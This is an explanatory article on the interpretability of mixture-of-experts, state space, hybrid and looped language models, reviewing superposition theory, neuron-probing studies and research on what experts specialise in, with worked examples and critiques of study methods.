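# Interpretability of state space models, mixture-of-experts and other alternatives to the dense transformer

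## What are these architectures, and what counts as interpreting them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its developers choose the architecture: which layers it has, in what order, and what arithmetic each layer performs. Training then sets the parameters, the billions of numbers that the layers use in that arithmetic. Nobody writes the procedures that a trained model uses, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases the model's developers do not understand them. Interpretability is the effort to work out those procedures by examining what happens inside the model.

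Researchers developed most interpretability methods on transformers, usually dense ones, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this focus by noting that transformers run the best-known assistants and that their modular layout happens to suit analysis. They also list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. The problem is pressing because many open models released in 2026 are no longer plain transformers. This raises the questions of whether existing methods still work on these models and whether the newer designs are easier or harder to understand.

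### The dense transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and keeps one such vector at each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. With h for the residual stream that enters a layer, a standard layer takes two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each step only adds, the vector at the end equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers contributed. That lets an analyst split the model's output into contributions from single components, which is why Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field. (Real models also rescale the vector along the way. For a given input the rescaling is close to a linear operation, so analysts mostly fold it into the neighbouring layers and move on.)

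Attn is the attention layer, the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token up to and including it. It scores the query against each key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. In "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might put 0.8 of its weight on "France", which would copy information about France to the position where the model has to predict the answer.

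The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons.

The alternatives keep most of the dense transformer's structure. Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward layer, state space models replace attention, and looped models run the same layers more than once.

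### Experts in place of one feed-forward layer

A mixture-of-experts layer holds many feed-forward networks, the experts, where a dense model has one. A small learned function, the router, scores all of them for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where x is the incoming vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it.

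Take a layer with four experts that runs two per token, and suppose the router gives them shares of 0.15, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.30. Experts 2 and 4 run. Dividing their shares by 0.80, so that the two sum to one, gives g₂ = 0.625 and g₄ = 0.375. If E₂(x) = (4, 0) and E₄(x) = (0, 8), then the layer adds

y = 0.625 × (4, 0) + 0.375 × (0, 8) = (2.5, 3)

to the residual stream. Experts 1 and 3 do no work and contribute exactly nothing.

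The routing ratio, the number of active experts divided by the total, is one half in this toy layer but far lower in real models. The large version of Qwen3.5 has 512 experts per layer, according to Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The router picks 10 of them for each token, and one additional shared expert always runs, so the ratio is about 2%. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Technical Report* says that the model's router activates 6 of 128 experts, just under 5%.

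Routing both helps and complicates analysis. It provides a short list of which experts ran for every token at every layer, a record that a dense model lacks. But the choice of experts is all or nothing. Suppose a change earlier in the network shifts expert 1's share to 0.23 and expert 4's to 0.22. Expert 4 drops out, so its contribution of 3 to the second coordinate disappears in one step instead of shrinking, and expert 1's output replaces it.

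### A fixed-size state in place of attention

Attention is precise, and it pays for the precision in memory. To process a new token the model needs the key and the value of every earlier one, and it stores them in a cache that grows with the text. A state space model carries a state of fixed size instead, and updates it at each token:

sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ sₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, sₜ is the recurrent state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ sets how much of the old state remains, Bₜ sets what the new token adds to it, and Cₜ sets what the layer reads from it. In Mamba, the best-known family, the layer computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ partly from the current token, so it can retain information about some text for a long time and discard the rest quickly.

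A state consisting of a single number shows how information about earlier inputs can be lost. Suppose A = 0.5, B = C = 1, and the state starts at zero. The inputs 1, 0, 2 produce the states 1, 0.5, 2.25, and the inputs 0, 0.5, 2 produce the states 0, 0.5, 2.25. Both sequences end in the same state, so the layer's later outputs cannot depend on which one it received. An attention cache would still hold a separate entry for each token. Real states are large enough that exact collisions hardly matter, but they still mix the tokens' contributions together instead of storing each one in its own location.

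The small model Qwen3.5-4B has both attention and recurrent layers, and their memory sizes can be calculated from the dimensions on Qwen's model card. An attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token (four heads, each with 256 numbers for the key and 256 for the value), or about 537 million at the model's full context of 262,144 tokens. A recurrent layer stores 32 matrices of 128 by 128, or 524,288 numbers, however long the text is. The two layers store the same amount at 256 tokens, which is about a paragraph or two of text.

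Those recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which belong to the related family of linear attention rather than to state space models. When such a layer receives a new value, it writes into the state only the part that the state does not already return. The similarity between the two families matters more here than the difference, because both compress the past into a state of fixed size. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem in the simplest version of linear attention. As the layer writes more associations into the same matrix, they interfere, so a query for one value also retrieves parts of others. Most later variants are designed to limit that interference by correcting old entries or letting them decay.

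### Hybrids and loops

Hybrid models use both recurrence and attention. The large Qwen3.5 has 60 layers in 15 groups. Each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers and then one attention layer, and an expert layer follows each of these four. NVIDIA's family relies more on recurrence. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a pattern of mostly Mamba-2 and expert layers, with only a few attention layers. NVIDIA says the Mamba layers do most of the sequence processing and keep memory use manageable, while attention compensates for the trouble pure state space models can have recalling exact associations. In smaller experiments, with models of 350 million parameters, Cerruti and colleagues also found that mixing in attention layers generally improved prediction, though it slowed training somewhat. Information about earlier text can therefore reach the current token by two routes, and somebody who inspects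 only the attention weights of Qwen3.5 is looking at a quarter of the layers that carry it.

A looped model passes its residual stream through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output, so its recurrence runs through depth at each token rather than along the text. Running four layers eight times gives 32 layers' worth of computation with the parameters of four, and some designs vary the number of passes with the difficulty of the input. Reusing layers makes common interpretability claims such as "layer 20 does this" ambiguous, because the same weights act on different inputs on each pass, perhaps to different effect. Latent reasoning is a related idea. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as readable text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model with latent reasoning carries some or all of those steps in vectors that never become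 text.

### What developers use in late 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, give the clearest view of current practice. The table shows some of the layouts that Qwen and NVIDIA have published. Qwen's are from its two model cards, and NVIDIA's are from the Nano report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and NVIDIA's (2026) model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

| Model | Layers that carry information between tokens | Feed-forward part | Parameters (total / active per token) |
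|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 attention | 512 experts, 10 routed and 1 shared | 397 billion / 17 billion |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24 Gated DeltaNet, 8 attention | dense | 4 billion / all |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 and attention | 128 experts, 6 routed | 31.6 billion / 3.2 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba and attention | experts | 550 billion / 55 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Mamba-2 and a few attention layers | experts | 30 billion / 3 billion |

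The table is only a sample, and it includes no pure state space models or looped models. Some developers don't use recurrence. DeepSeek-V3, as Barez and colleagues note, combines expert layers with a variant of attention called Multi-Head Latent Attention. Developers also continue to release expert models. In October, NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which activates 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters per token. Still, even the small Qwen model in the table, which has no experts, uses recurrence in three out of four layers.

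The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier Kimi Linear, with a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention and a variant of expert layers. Kimi K3 also has Attention Residuals, an explicit pathway between layers at different depths. The other designs leave the residual stream as a plain running sum, but in Kimi K3 that sum is no longer the only way information gets from one layer to another.

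### What interpreting a model involves

Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. They divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Guessing from how a person would do the task is a poor substitute for these steps. For example, one small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only in retrospect.

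Architecture matters most in the first step. The obvious parts to study are those that developers built in, but these have worked poorly as units of interpretation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, such as chess notation and recipes. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept, such as the colour blue. Attention heads are often polysemantic too, and whole layers are too coarse to serve as units. Experts are also built-in parts, and they may not work any better.

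Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a model represents, usually as directions in its activations (the values inside it as it runs). For the feature "this request deserves a refusal", the activations shift along a particular direction as the model moves towards refusing. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. For example, a plane has two dimensions but can hold three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. A full-strength reading on one arrow then also shows up as −0.5 on each of the other two, which is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough room for every feature. A design that reduces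 superposition therefore does not necessarily reduce polysemanticity, or vice versa.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate features that overlap in a model's activations. It rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of many thousands, so a list of 4,000 numbers might become "0.7 of France plus 0.4 of asking a question". The result can mislead, because some of the features may play no part in the model's computation.

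A simpler method is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final output step to the residual stream partway through the network. For example, after layer 12 of 24, the most likely next token for "The capital of France is" may already be "Paris".

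To find out what information the model uses, researchers change its internal values and observe how its output changes. In activation patching, they replace an internal value with one from another run. For example, they ask the model for the capital of France and then for the capital of Italy, copy one vector from the Italian run into the French one, and check whether the answer changes to Rome. If it does, that vector carried information about the country. Steering uses the same kind of intervention to control the model's behavior. Adding the refusal direction to the residual stream, for instance, makes a model decline a harmless request, but this does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

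### Four meanings of "easier to interpret"

All these tools need a place to read a model's internal state, a place to change it, and units meaningful enough to name. Architectures differ in all three, so the claim that one is easier to interpret can mean at least four things, and an architecture can be easier in one sense but not in another.

Most people seem to have in mind units that each stand for one thing. If each neuron or expert had a single describable function, breaking the model into parts would take almost no work.

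A separate question is whether an analyst can access and trace everything in the model that carries information. In a transformer, each cache entry comes from one residual stream vector at one position, so its origin is clear. In Qwen3.5-4B, the residual stream at a given layer and position has 2,560 numbers, while the states of the 24 recurrent layers together hold about 12.6 million, each combining information from all the tokens so far. A probe on the residual stream alone can miss information in those states until the model reads it out at a later token.

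Another question is whether edits have predictable effects, and even dense transformers do badly on this. Barez and colleagues warn that finding and confirming a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for one that a researcher disables. Routers add sudden switches, as in the four-expert example, and recurrent states make the effects of an edit persist. With A fixed at 0.5, an edit of size 1 to the state shrinks to 0.5 after one token and 0.25 after two, which is easy to predict. But when A depends on the token, the same edit may vanish at the next token or last for pages of text.

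The computing power and time that interpretability work requires often determine what researchers study. Mechanistic work takes computing power and a great deal of researchers' time, and most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token at a time. The large Qwen3.5 has 60 layers of 512 routed experts, or 30,720 in all. If routing is spread evenly, each expert processes about one token in 51, so collecting a given number of examples for one expert takes about 51 times as much text as it would for a dense layer. However, only 600 of the experts run for any single token, which narrows the search when explaining one prediction.

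A design can be more interpretable in one sense and less in another. Concept bottleneck models force their computation through a set of concepts that people chose in advance. This makes their units as interpretable as units can be, but accuracy suffers when the set leaves something out. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, so the named concepts no longer account for everything that passes. Fixed-size states gather the past in one place, but blend it together there. Researchers hope that mixture-of-experts models will have cleaner units, which they can check neuron by neuron, but these models also switch abruptly between experts and have thousands more parts to describe.

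## Do neurons inside experts stand for single concepts more often than neurons in dense models?

Whether superposition helps a network depends on how much computation its neurons use, and routing changes that amount. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first made this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a dense layer, every neuron runs on every token. A neuron reserved for Harry Potter (their example) uses as much computation on a scientific paper as on a fan site. A network with a fixed amount of computation therefore does better to share that neuron among several rare topics, which seldom come up together, so the interference seldom matters.

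An expert layer can have many neurons but compute only some of them for each token. If it runs 8 of its 64 experts, it has eight times as many neurons as it uses on any one token. Rare topics can then have their own neurons, as long as the neurons a token needs are in the same few experts. Superposition relies on features occurring much less often than neurons run. Mixture-of-experts models narrow this gap by running each neuron less often, so Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition.

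The argument is strongest for a model that spends computation only on the neurons that respond, because splitting a neuron shared by several concepts into dedicated ones would then require no extra computation. No real model reaches this limit, and Elhage and colleagues thought it was probably too optimistic. Once the router picks an expert, all of that expert's neurons run, often a thousand or more, so splitting a neuron within an expert still adds computation, and concepts still have a reason to share neurons.

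### A toy model with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea in networks small enough to measure interference directly. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Expert e does this in two steps:

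h = Wᵉ x

x̂ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀ h + bᵉ)

Here h has only m entries, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix Wᵉ is the direction in which the expert stores feature i. A router picks and weights the experts as in a full-size model. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers marked as important. The dense version is a single expert that has all the dimensions.

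Two features interfere to the extent that their columns point the same way. One comparison used inputs with 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions, and a mixture of three two-dimensional experts, one of which ran per input. The dense network stored 10 features and the mixture stored 8. Any two stored features could interfere in the dense network, but features in different experts had zero interference, so a table of the mixture's pairwise overlaps split into separate blocks. This separation follows partly from the construction, since experts have separate weights and only one ran at a time. Training determines how many features each expert stores, and some experts still had superposition.

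To measure crowding, Chaudhari and colleagues counted features per dimension. With a for the number of active experts, the measure is

F = (1/a) Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m, summed over all experts,

where ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Wᵉ, and pₑ is how often expert e runs. A well-stored feature has a column of length about 1 and an ignored feature a column of length about 0, so ‖Wᵉ‖² roughly counts the features that the expert holds. Three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane give 3/2 = 1.5 features per dimension. If a second expert holds two features at right angles, its figure is 1, and if the router uses each expert half the time, F is 1.25. Anything above 1 means superposition.

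The main test used 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The researchers compared a dense network with mixtures of 4 experts of 5 dimensions each, 10 experts of 2 dimensions each, and 20 experts of 1 dimension each. The dense network had the most features per dimension. This ratio fell as the number of experts rose, and the mixtures tended to level off at around one.

The paper attributes this to "network sparsity", its name for a low routing ratio, but the ratio hardly changed in this test. The mixtures ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, which are ratios of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25. The number and size of the experts changed instead. The measure is also ambiguous, because the paper defines pₑ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average share of the router's weight. If pₑ is the probability, the values sum to a, the number of experts that run, so dividing by a gives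 a proper average. If pₑ is the share, the values sum to 1, and dividing by a would by itself make the 20-expert network look five times less crowded than it is.

The mixtures had less superposition, but they rebuilt their inputs less accurately than the dense network did. Their loss was higher by about 0.03 to 0.08 at every level of sparsity, though the gap shrank as experts were added. That is what one would expect if superposition is useful, because the dense network fits more features into the same space. However, the comparison somewhat favored the dense network, which used all 20 dimensions on every input while the mixtures used four or five. Elhage and colleagues' argument concerns models with equal computation, but this test held total parameters equal.

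Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for a phase change. In dense toy models, a small change in how rare or how important a feature is can flip it abruptly from ignored to stored cleanly, or from stored cleanly to superposed. Elhage and colleagues found this hopeful because a sharp boundary implies a region with no superposition, and developers might be able to push models into it. When Chaudhari and colleagues moved from one expert to two or three, the sharp boundaries disappeared. For feature sparsities of roughly 0.48 to 0.7, neighbouring settings gave an irregular mix of clean, superposed and ignored features, even though the researchers trained ten networks for each setting and kept the best. Some experts did store features much more cleanly than the dense network. This experiment did lower the routing ratio, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, but each added expert also brought extra dimensions,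 so total capacity grew too.

The experts still had a lot of superposition. The researchers trained 100 networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each. Of the resulting 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature free of superposition and another 387 had exactly one. In principle, a mixture can avoid superposition entirely if at most five features are ever active together, each expert has five dimensions, and there is one expert for every possible set of five features. With 100 features, that requires about 75 million experts.

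Chaudhari and colleagues say they use "monosemantic" as shorthand for low superposition, which also limits what their results show. As Barez and colleagues stress, neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. If a network stores one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71), the two don't interfere, yet each entry of the vector responds to both. In Chaudhari and colleagues' toy model, no nonlinear function acts on the separate entries of h, so nothing encourages features to line up with them. The results are therefore about superposition, and finding out whether a single neuron inside a real expert stands for one concept requires a different test.

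### Probing single neurons in real models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed the k-sparse probe for dense transformers in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. It is a classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from the activations of only k neurons. To probe for the concept "this token is part of a LaTeX subscript" in the simplest version, the researcher compares each neuron's average activation on subscripts with its average on other tokens, keeps the k neurons with the largest differences, and trains the classifier on those alone. If one neuron does as well as 64, the concept can be read from a single neuron, whereas if performance climbs steadily with k, the information is spread across many.

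Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, applied this method to 12 language models, six dense and six with experts. All are general-purpose models, unlike models such as MoE-X and Monet, whose developers changed the expert layer to encourage single-concept units. The study covered 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX properties, 20 kinds of code element and 10 surface properties such as containing a digit. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, with k from 1 to 64, and reported the best layer or expert for each concept.

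The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged tokens that really have the property) with recall R (the share of tokens with the property that the probe flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Experts scored higher than dense layers in all four categories and for nearly every concept. The gap was widest at k = 1, where experts often scored close to their maximum and dense layers scored poorly. To check whether the extra parameters of expert models explain this, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE scored clearly higher even though it uses only about 1.3 billion of them per token. Among the expert models, Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 experts (a ratio of 0.25), scored higher than its dense counterparts but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 (about 0.06). Herbst and colleagues conclude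 that sparse routing, not raw capacity, is the main cause, and that the industry's move to sparser routing is making models more monosemantic as a side effect.

The 2022 argument predicts this pattern, which appears in models in practical use. But several features of the design would produce a similar pattern even if expert neurons stood for single concepts no more often than neurons in dense models.

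### What else could produce the gap

The most important caveat is that the probes had an easier task on experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that this routing already does some coarse sorting. For example, a neuron that fires on both closing brackets and German nouns would look polysemantic in a dense layer, but the same neuron would look monosemantic in an expert that never receives German text.

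The filter can also change the balance of positive and negative examples. The researchers balanced them before applying it and don't report the balance afterwards. Suppose an expert receives 90 subscripts and 10 other tokens. A probe that labels every token a subscript, regardless of the neurons, has precision 0.9 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. On a balanced set, the same probe gets 0.67. Recall also counts only the tokens the expert receives. If 2,500 tokens have the property and the expert receives 300 of them, perfect recall means that the neuron detects those 300, or 12% of the total.

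The filtered score is still the right one for studying what an expert's neuron means when it runs, provided the mix of examples is fair. The neuron contributes nothing on tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so those tokens can be left out. But a high filtered score doesn't show that the neuron itself has less superposition, since the score may be high because of how the router selects tokens.

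The number of probes also affects the comparison. For each concept, the study reports the best score from 32 layers in OLMo-7B and from 1,024 experts (64 in each of 16 layers) in OLMoE. A maximum over more attempts tends to be higher, even when the attempts are no better. If every probe had a true score of 0.80 and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 32 would average about 0.86 and the best of 1,024 about 0.90. The study split its tokens into a training set and a test set, with no third set for choosing the best probe, so the reported scores include any boost from chance.

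The trend across routing ratios has the same problem. The figures below come from multiplying the number of experts per layer by the number of layers, using the model details that Herbst and colleagues list.

| Model | Experts active / total per layer | Routing ratio | Experts to choose from | Neurons per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 / 8 | 0.25 | 256 | 14,336 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 / 32 | 0.13 | 768 | 2,880 |
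| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 0.13 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 / 66 | 0.09 | 1,848 | 1,536 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 / 65 | 0.06 | 3,055 | 1,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 0.06 | 6,144 | 768 |

Models with sparser routing have more experts from which to take the maximum score, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 24 times as many as Mixtral. Each of its experts is also tested on fewer tokens. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for the test, compared with about 312 test tokens for a Mixtral expert. Smaller tests give noisier scores, and noise raises the maximum further. The two models also come from different developers and were trained on different data, and the researchers compressed only Mixtral to 8-bit precision.

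Even the two OLMo models differ in their training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Deconstructing Pre-training* and flagged this difference as a possible confound. OLMo-7B trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, and OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion from a mix with more code and mathematics. The mix matters here because 32 of the 58 concepts are about code or LaTeX.

Wang and colleagues also disabled the top 1% of feed-forward neurons by importance in each model. Accuracy on a set of relational facts, such as which country a capital belongs to, fell by about 35% in OLMoE and about 96% in OLMo. They read this as a sign that OLMoE stores knowledge in a more distributed way, though this comparison has the same confound as the earlier one. Neurons could still stand for single concepts if many of them carry overlapping information, but the result complicates the idea that each concept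 is stored in just one neuron.

Even with a fair comparison, a high score at k = 1 would not fully establish that a neuron stands for one thing. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that almost perfectly picked out a compound word such as "social security" in their test set, but fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a much wider range of text. A probe only shows that a neuron separates the examples in the probe's dataset, so it can't rule out other things the neuron might respond to.

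A low score at k = 1 is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model that represents athletes with separate neurons for separate sports. No single neuron then detects all athletes, although each is easy to interpret. A dense layer might likewise have one neuron for years and another for prices, while an expert that receives mostly years would need only the year neuron. The dense layer would then score lower on digits because its neurons were narrower than the researcher's label, which doesn't make them less interpretable.

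The choice of concepts also limits the result. Nouns, capital letters and function calls are common in the training data. The theory of superposition predicts that common, important features get their own neurons first, while rare ones have to share. Elhage and colleagues give the example of facts about people with only a modest public presence, who probably appear less than once in a million tokens. If experts reduce the need for features to share neurons, the effect should be largest for rare features, but the 58 concepts don't include any this rare.

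The probing study supports the fairly narrow claim that, on the tokens an expert receives, one of its neurons is often enough to identify a common property. Lower superposition would explain this and may well contribute, but the study can't show how much.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Most of these problems have simple remedies. To measure how much the router contributes, a researcher could test the dense model on the same tokens that each expert received. If the gap disappears, the router's sorting caused it. A researcher could also make an expert process tokens that the router had sent elsewhere, though the results might mean little because the expert wasn't trained on such tokens. Rebalancing the examples after the filter would correct the inflated F1 scores.

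To make the candidate pools equal in size, one could split the dense layers into blocks as wide as an expert and draw the same number of blocks and experts. OLMo-7B has enough neurons for about 340 blocks of 1,024. The best-scoring candidate should be chosen on one set of tokens and scored on another. Rerunning the whole procedure with shuffled labels would show how high a score selection can produce by chance.

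Comparing a dense model and an expert model trained as a pair reduces the effect of differences in training. *OLMoE* (2024) reports such a pair, trained with the same configuration on 130 billion tokens. The dense layers have 8,192 neurons, and the expert layers run 8 of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, so both use 8,192 neurons per token. The expert model reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens, so it would be best to compare the two both at equal training and at equal performance.

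Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a small matched pair. The two five-layer models had the same number of active parameters and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories. The researchers then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that represents two models' activations with one common set of features, on the output of the third layer. It found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 unique to the dense model and 910 unique to the expert model. They conclude that the expert model learns fewer but more specialised features. The evidence for specialisation is weak, because the features unique to the expert model were active more often than the shared ones, which is odd for specialised features, and the researchers have not yet checked what any of the features mean. The study also looked at whole-layer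 outputs, so it doesn't show whether individual neurons differ between the models, but the same pair would suit a probing test well.

The routing ratio is harder to isolate. Running fewer experts of the same size lowers the ratio but also cuts computation per token. Adding experts lowers it while keeping computation steady, but raises the total number of parameters. Shrinking the experts to compensate changes their width. Attributing the trend to the ratio would require training a grid of models that varies these factors separately, which would be expensive at a realistic model size.

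Even with these controls, a result about neurons would not show that the same is true of whole experts. Herbst and colleagues treat interpretable neurons as grounds for labeling whole experts in plain language, but an expert can consist of neurons that each stand for a single concept and have little to do with each other. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts typically serve many unrelated features.

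## What do experts specialise in, and can the router's choices be explained?

Researchers have proposed four accounts of what an expert specialises in. It might cover a broad domain, such as biology or computer code. It might handle one type of token, such as punctuation. It might perform a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Or it might handle a collection of unrelated fine-grained features, such as words for injuries and names of electronic components.

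The usefulness of the routing record depends on what the experts specialise in. If each expert covers a domain, token type or narrow task, a short label can describe it, and the list of experts that ran roughly summarises the computation. But if an expert handles a mixed collection, its label must list several items, and an analyst who knows that the expert ran still doesn't know which item mattered.

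### Broad domains and token types

The domain account does badly in direct tests. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. The text came from 16 parts of the Pile, a large collection sorted by source, such as scientific papers, legal documents and code. For each expert Eᵢ and source u, they calculated

p(u | Eᵢ) / p(u),

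which is the source's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 10% of the text but 30% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3. Dedicated domain experts would produce many ratios near 0 and a few very high ones. A few experts did spike on code or scientific papers, but in early, middle and late layers most ratios were close to 1.

*The Illusion of Specialization*, a 2026 paper, looked for generalists instead. It ranked experts by their average routing weight in each of nine groups of exam subjects, then selected those near the top in more than 80% of the groups. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), this and similar studies found that a small set of experts receives most of the routing weight in every domain, and that some of the remaining experts respond to particular domains.

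Some evidence also seems to favour the view that experts specialise by domain. Lasy and colleagues mention work in which removing a small set of experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off, and other work in which a model kept most of its coding ability after losing half its experts. They point out that these results show that certain experts take part in a task, but not that they do only that task.

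Token types explain more, though how much depends on the model and the layer. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from the experts each token usually went to, with an F1 of 0.56 in a late-middle layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. Context matters more in deeper layers. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a passage about code, the first layer of gpt-oss-20b used mostly the same experts for both, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

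Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, offer an explanation. The router multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with one row per expert, so with 32 experts it can respond to at most 32 directions out of a few thousand. They therefore split the vector into two parts at right angles to each other:

h = h_visible + h_blind

Changing h_blind does not affect any expert's score. In all six models tested, h_blind contained most of the information about the text's language and the token's identity and position. The imbalance was greatest in the middle layers, where the router has almost no access to these surface properties.

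### Labelling experts by their strongest effects

Herbst and colleagues, who ran the probing study of single neurons, argue that experts perform narrow tasks. They base this on written labels for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

To find the text on which an expert matters most, they ranked tokens by the size of what the expert adds to the residual stream:

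gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

The router's weight gᵢ alone would be a poor guide to an expert's effect, because an expert that runs can still output a vector close to zero. In the earlier four-expert example, expert 2 had the larger weight (0.625 against 0.375), but expert 4 had the larger effect (3 against 2.5).

The researchers split 2 million tokens from the Pile into 32-token snippets. For each expert, they scored every snippet by its highest-ranking token and kept the top 40. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, received 20 of these, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each snippet's highest-ranking token, according to the logit lens, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. In a separate step, the same model saw ten of the remaining 20 snippets mixed with ten on which other experts in the layer were active, and judged which fit the description.

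Most experts reached an F1 above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. According to their labels, one OLMoE expert closes LaTeX environments and another predicts the mechanics of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

A good description doesn't prove that an expert affects the output as described, so Herbst and colleagues added a trigger-target test. For ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, they generated 20 short texts from each expert's label, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked the layer's 64 experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or at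 least in the top eight. When the text was written for another expert, the labelled expert did not run in 80% of cases.

These results are weaker than they look. OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target will rank in the top eight. The control result is also unremarkable, since with even routing an expert would be inactive for 87.5% of tokens. The test shows that a label can predict when its expert will run, but it can't show what else the expert does, because every matched text came from the label.

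Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without written labels. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into k clusters of similar tokens, with k ranging from 10 to 5,000. At k = 5,000, the clusters are narrow enough that one consists of words about bees and honey. For each expert, they measured how far its mix of clusters differed from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LaTeX expert scored only 0.07 for the tokens it received, even at k = 5,000, but its score for the tokens it promoted rose from 0.05 at k = 10 to 0.35 at k = 5,000. Late layers generally showed the same rise, which the researchers take as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains.

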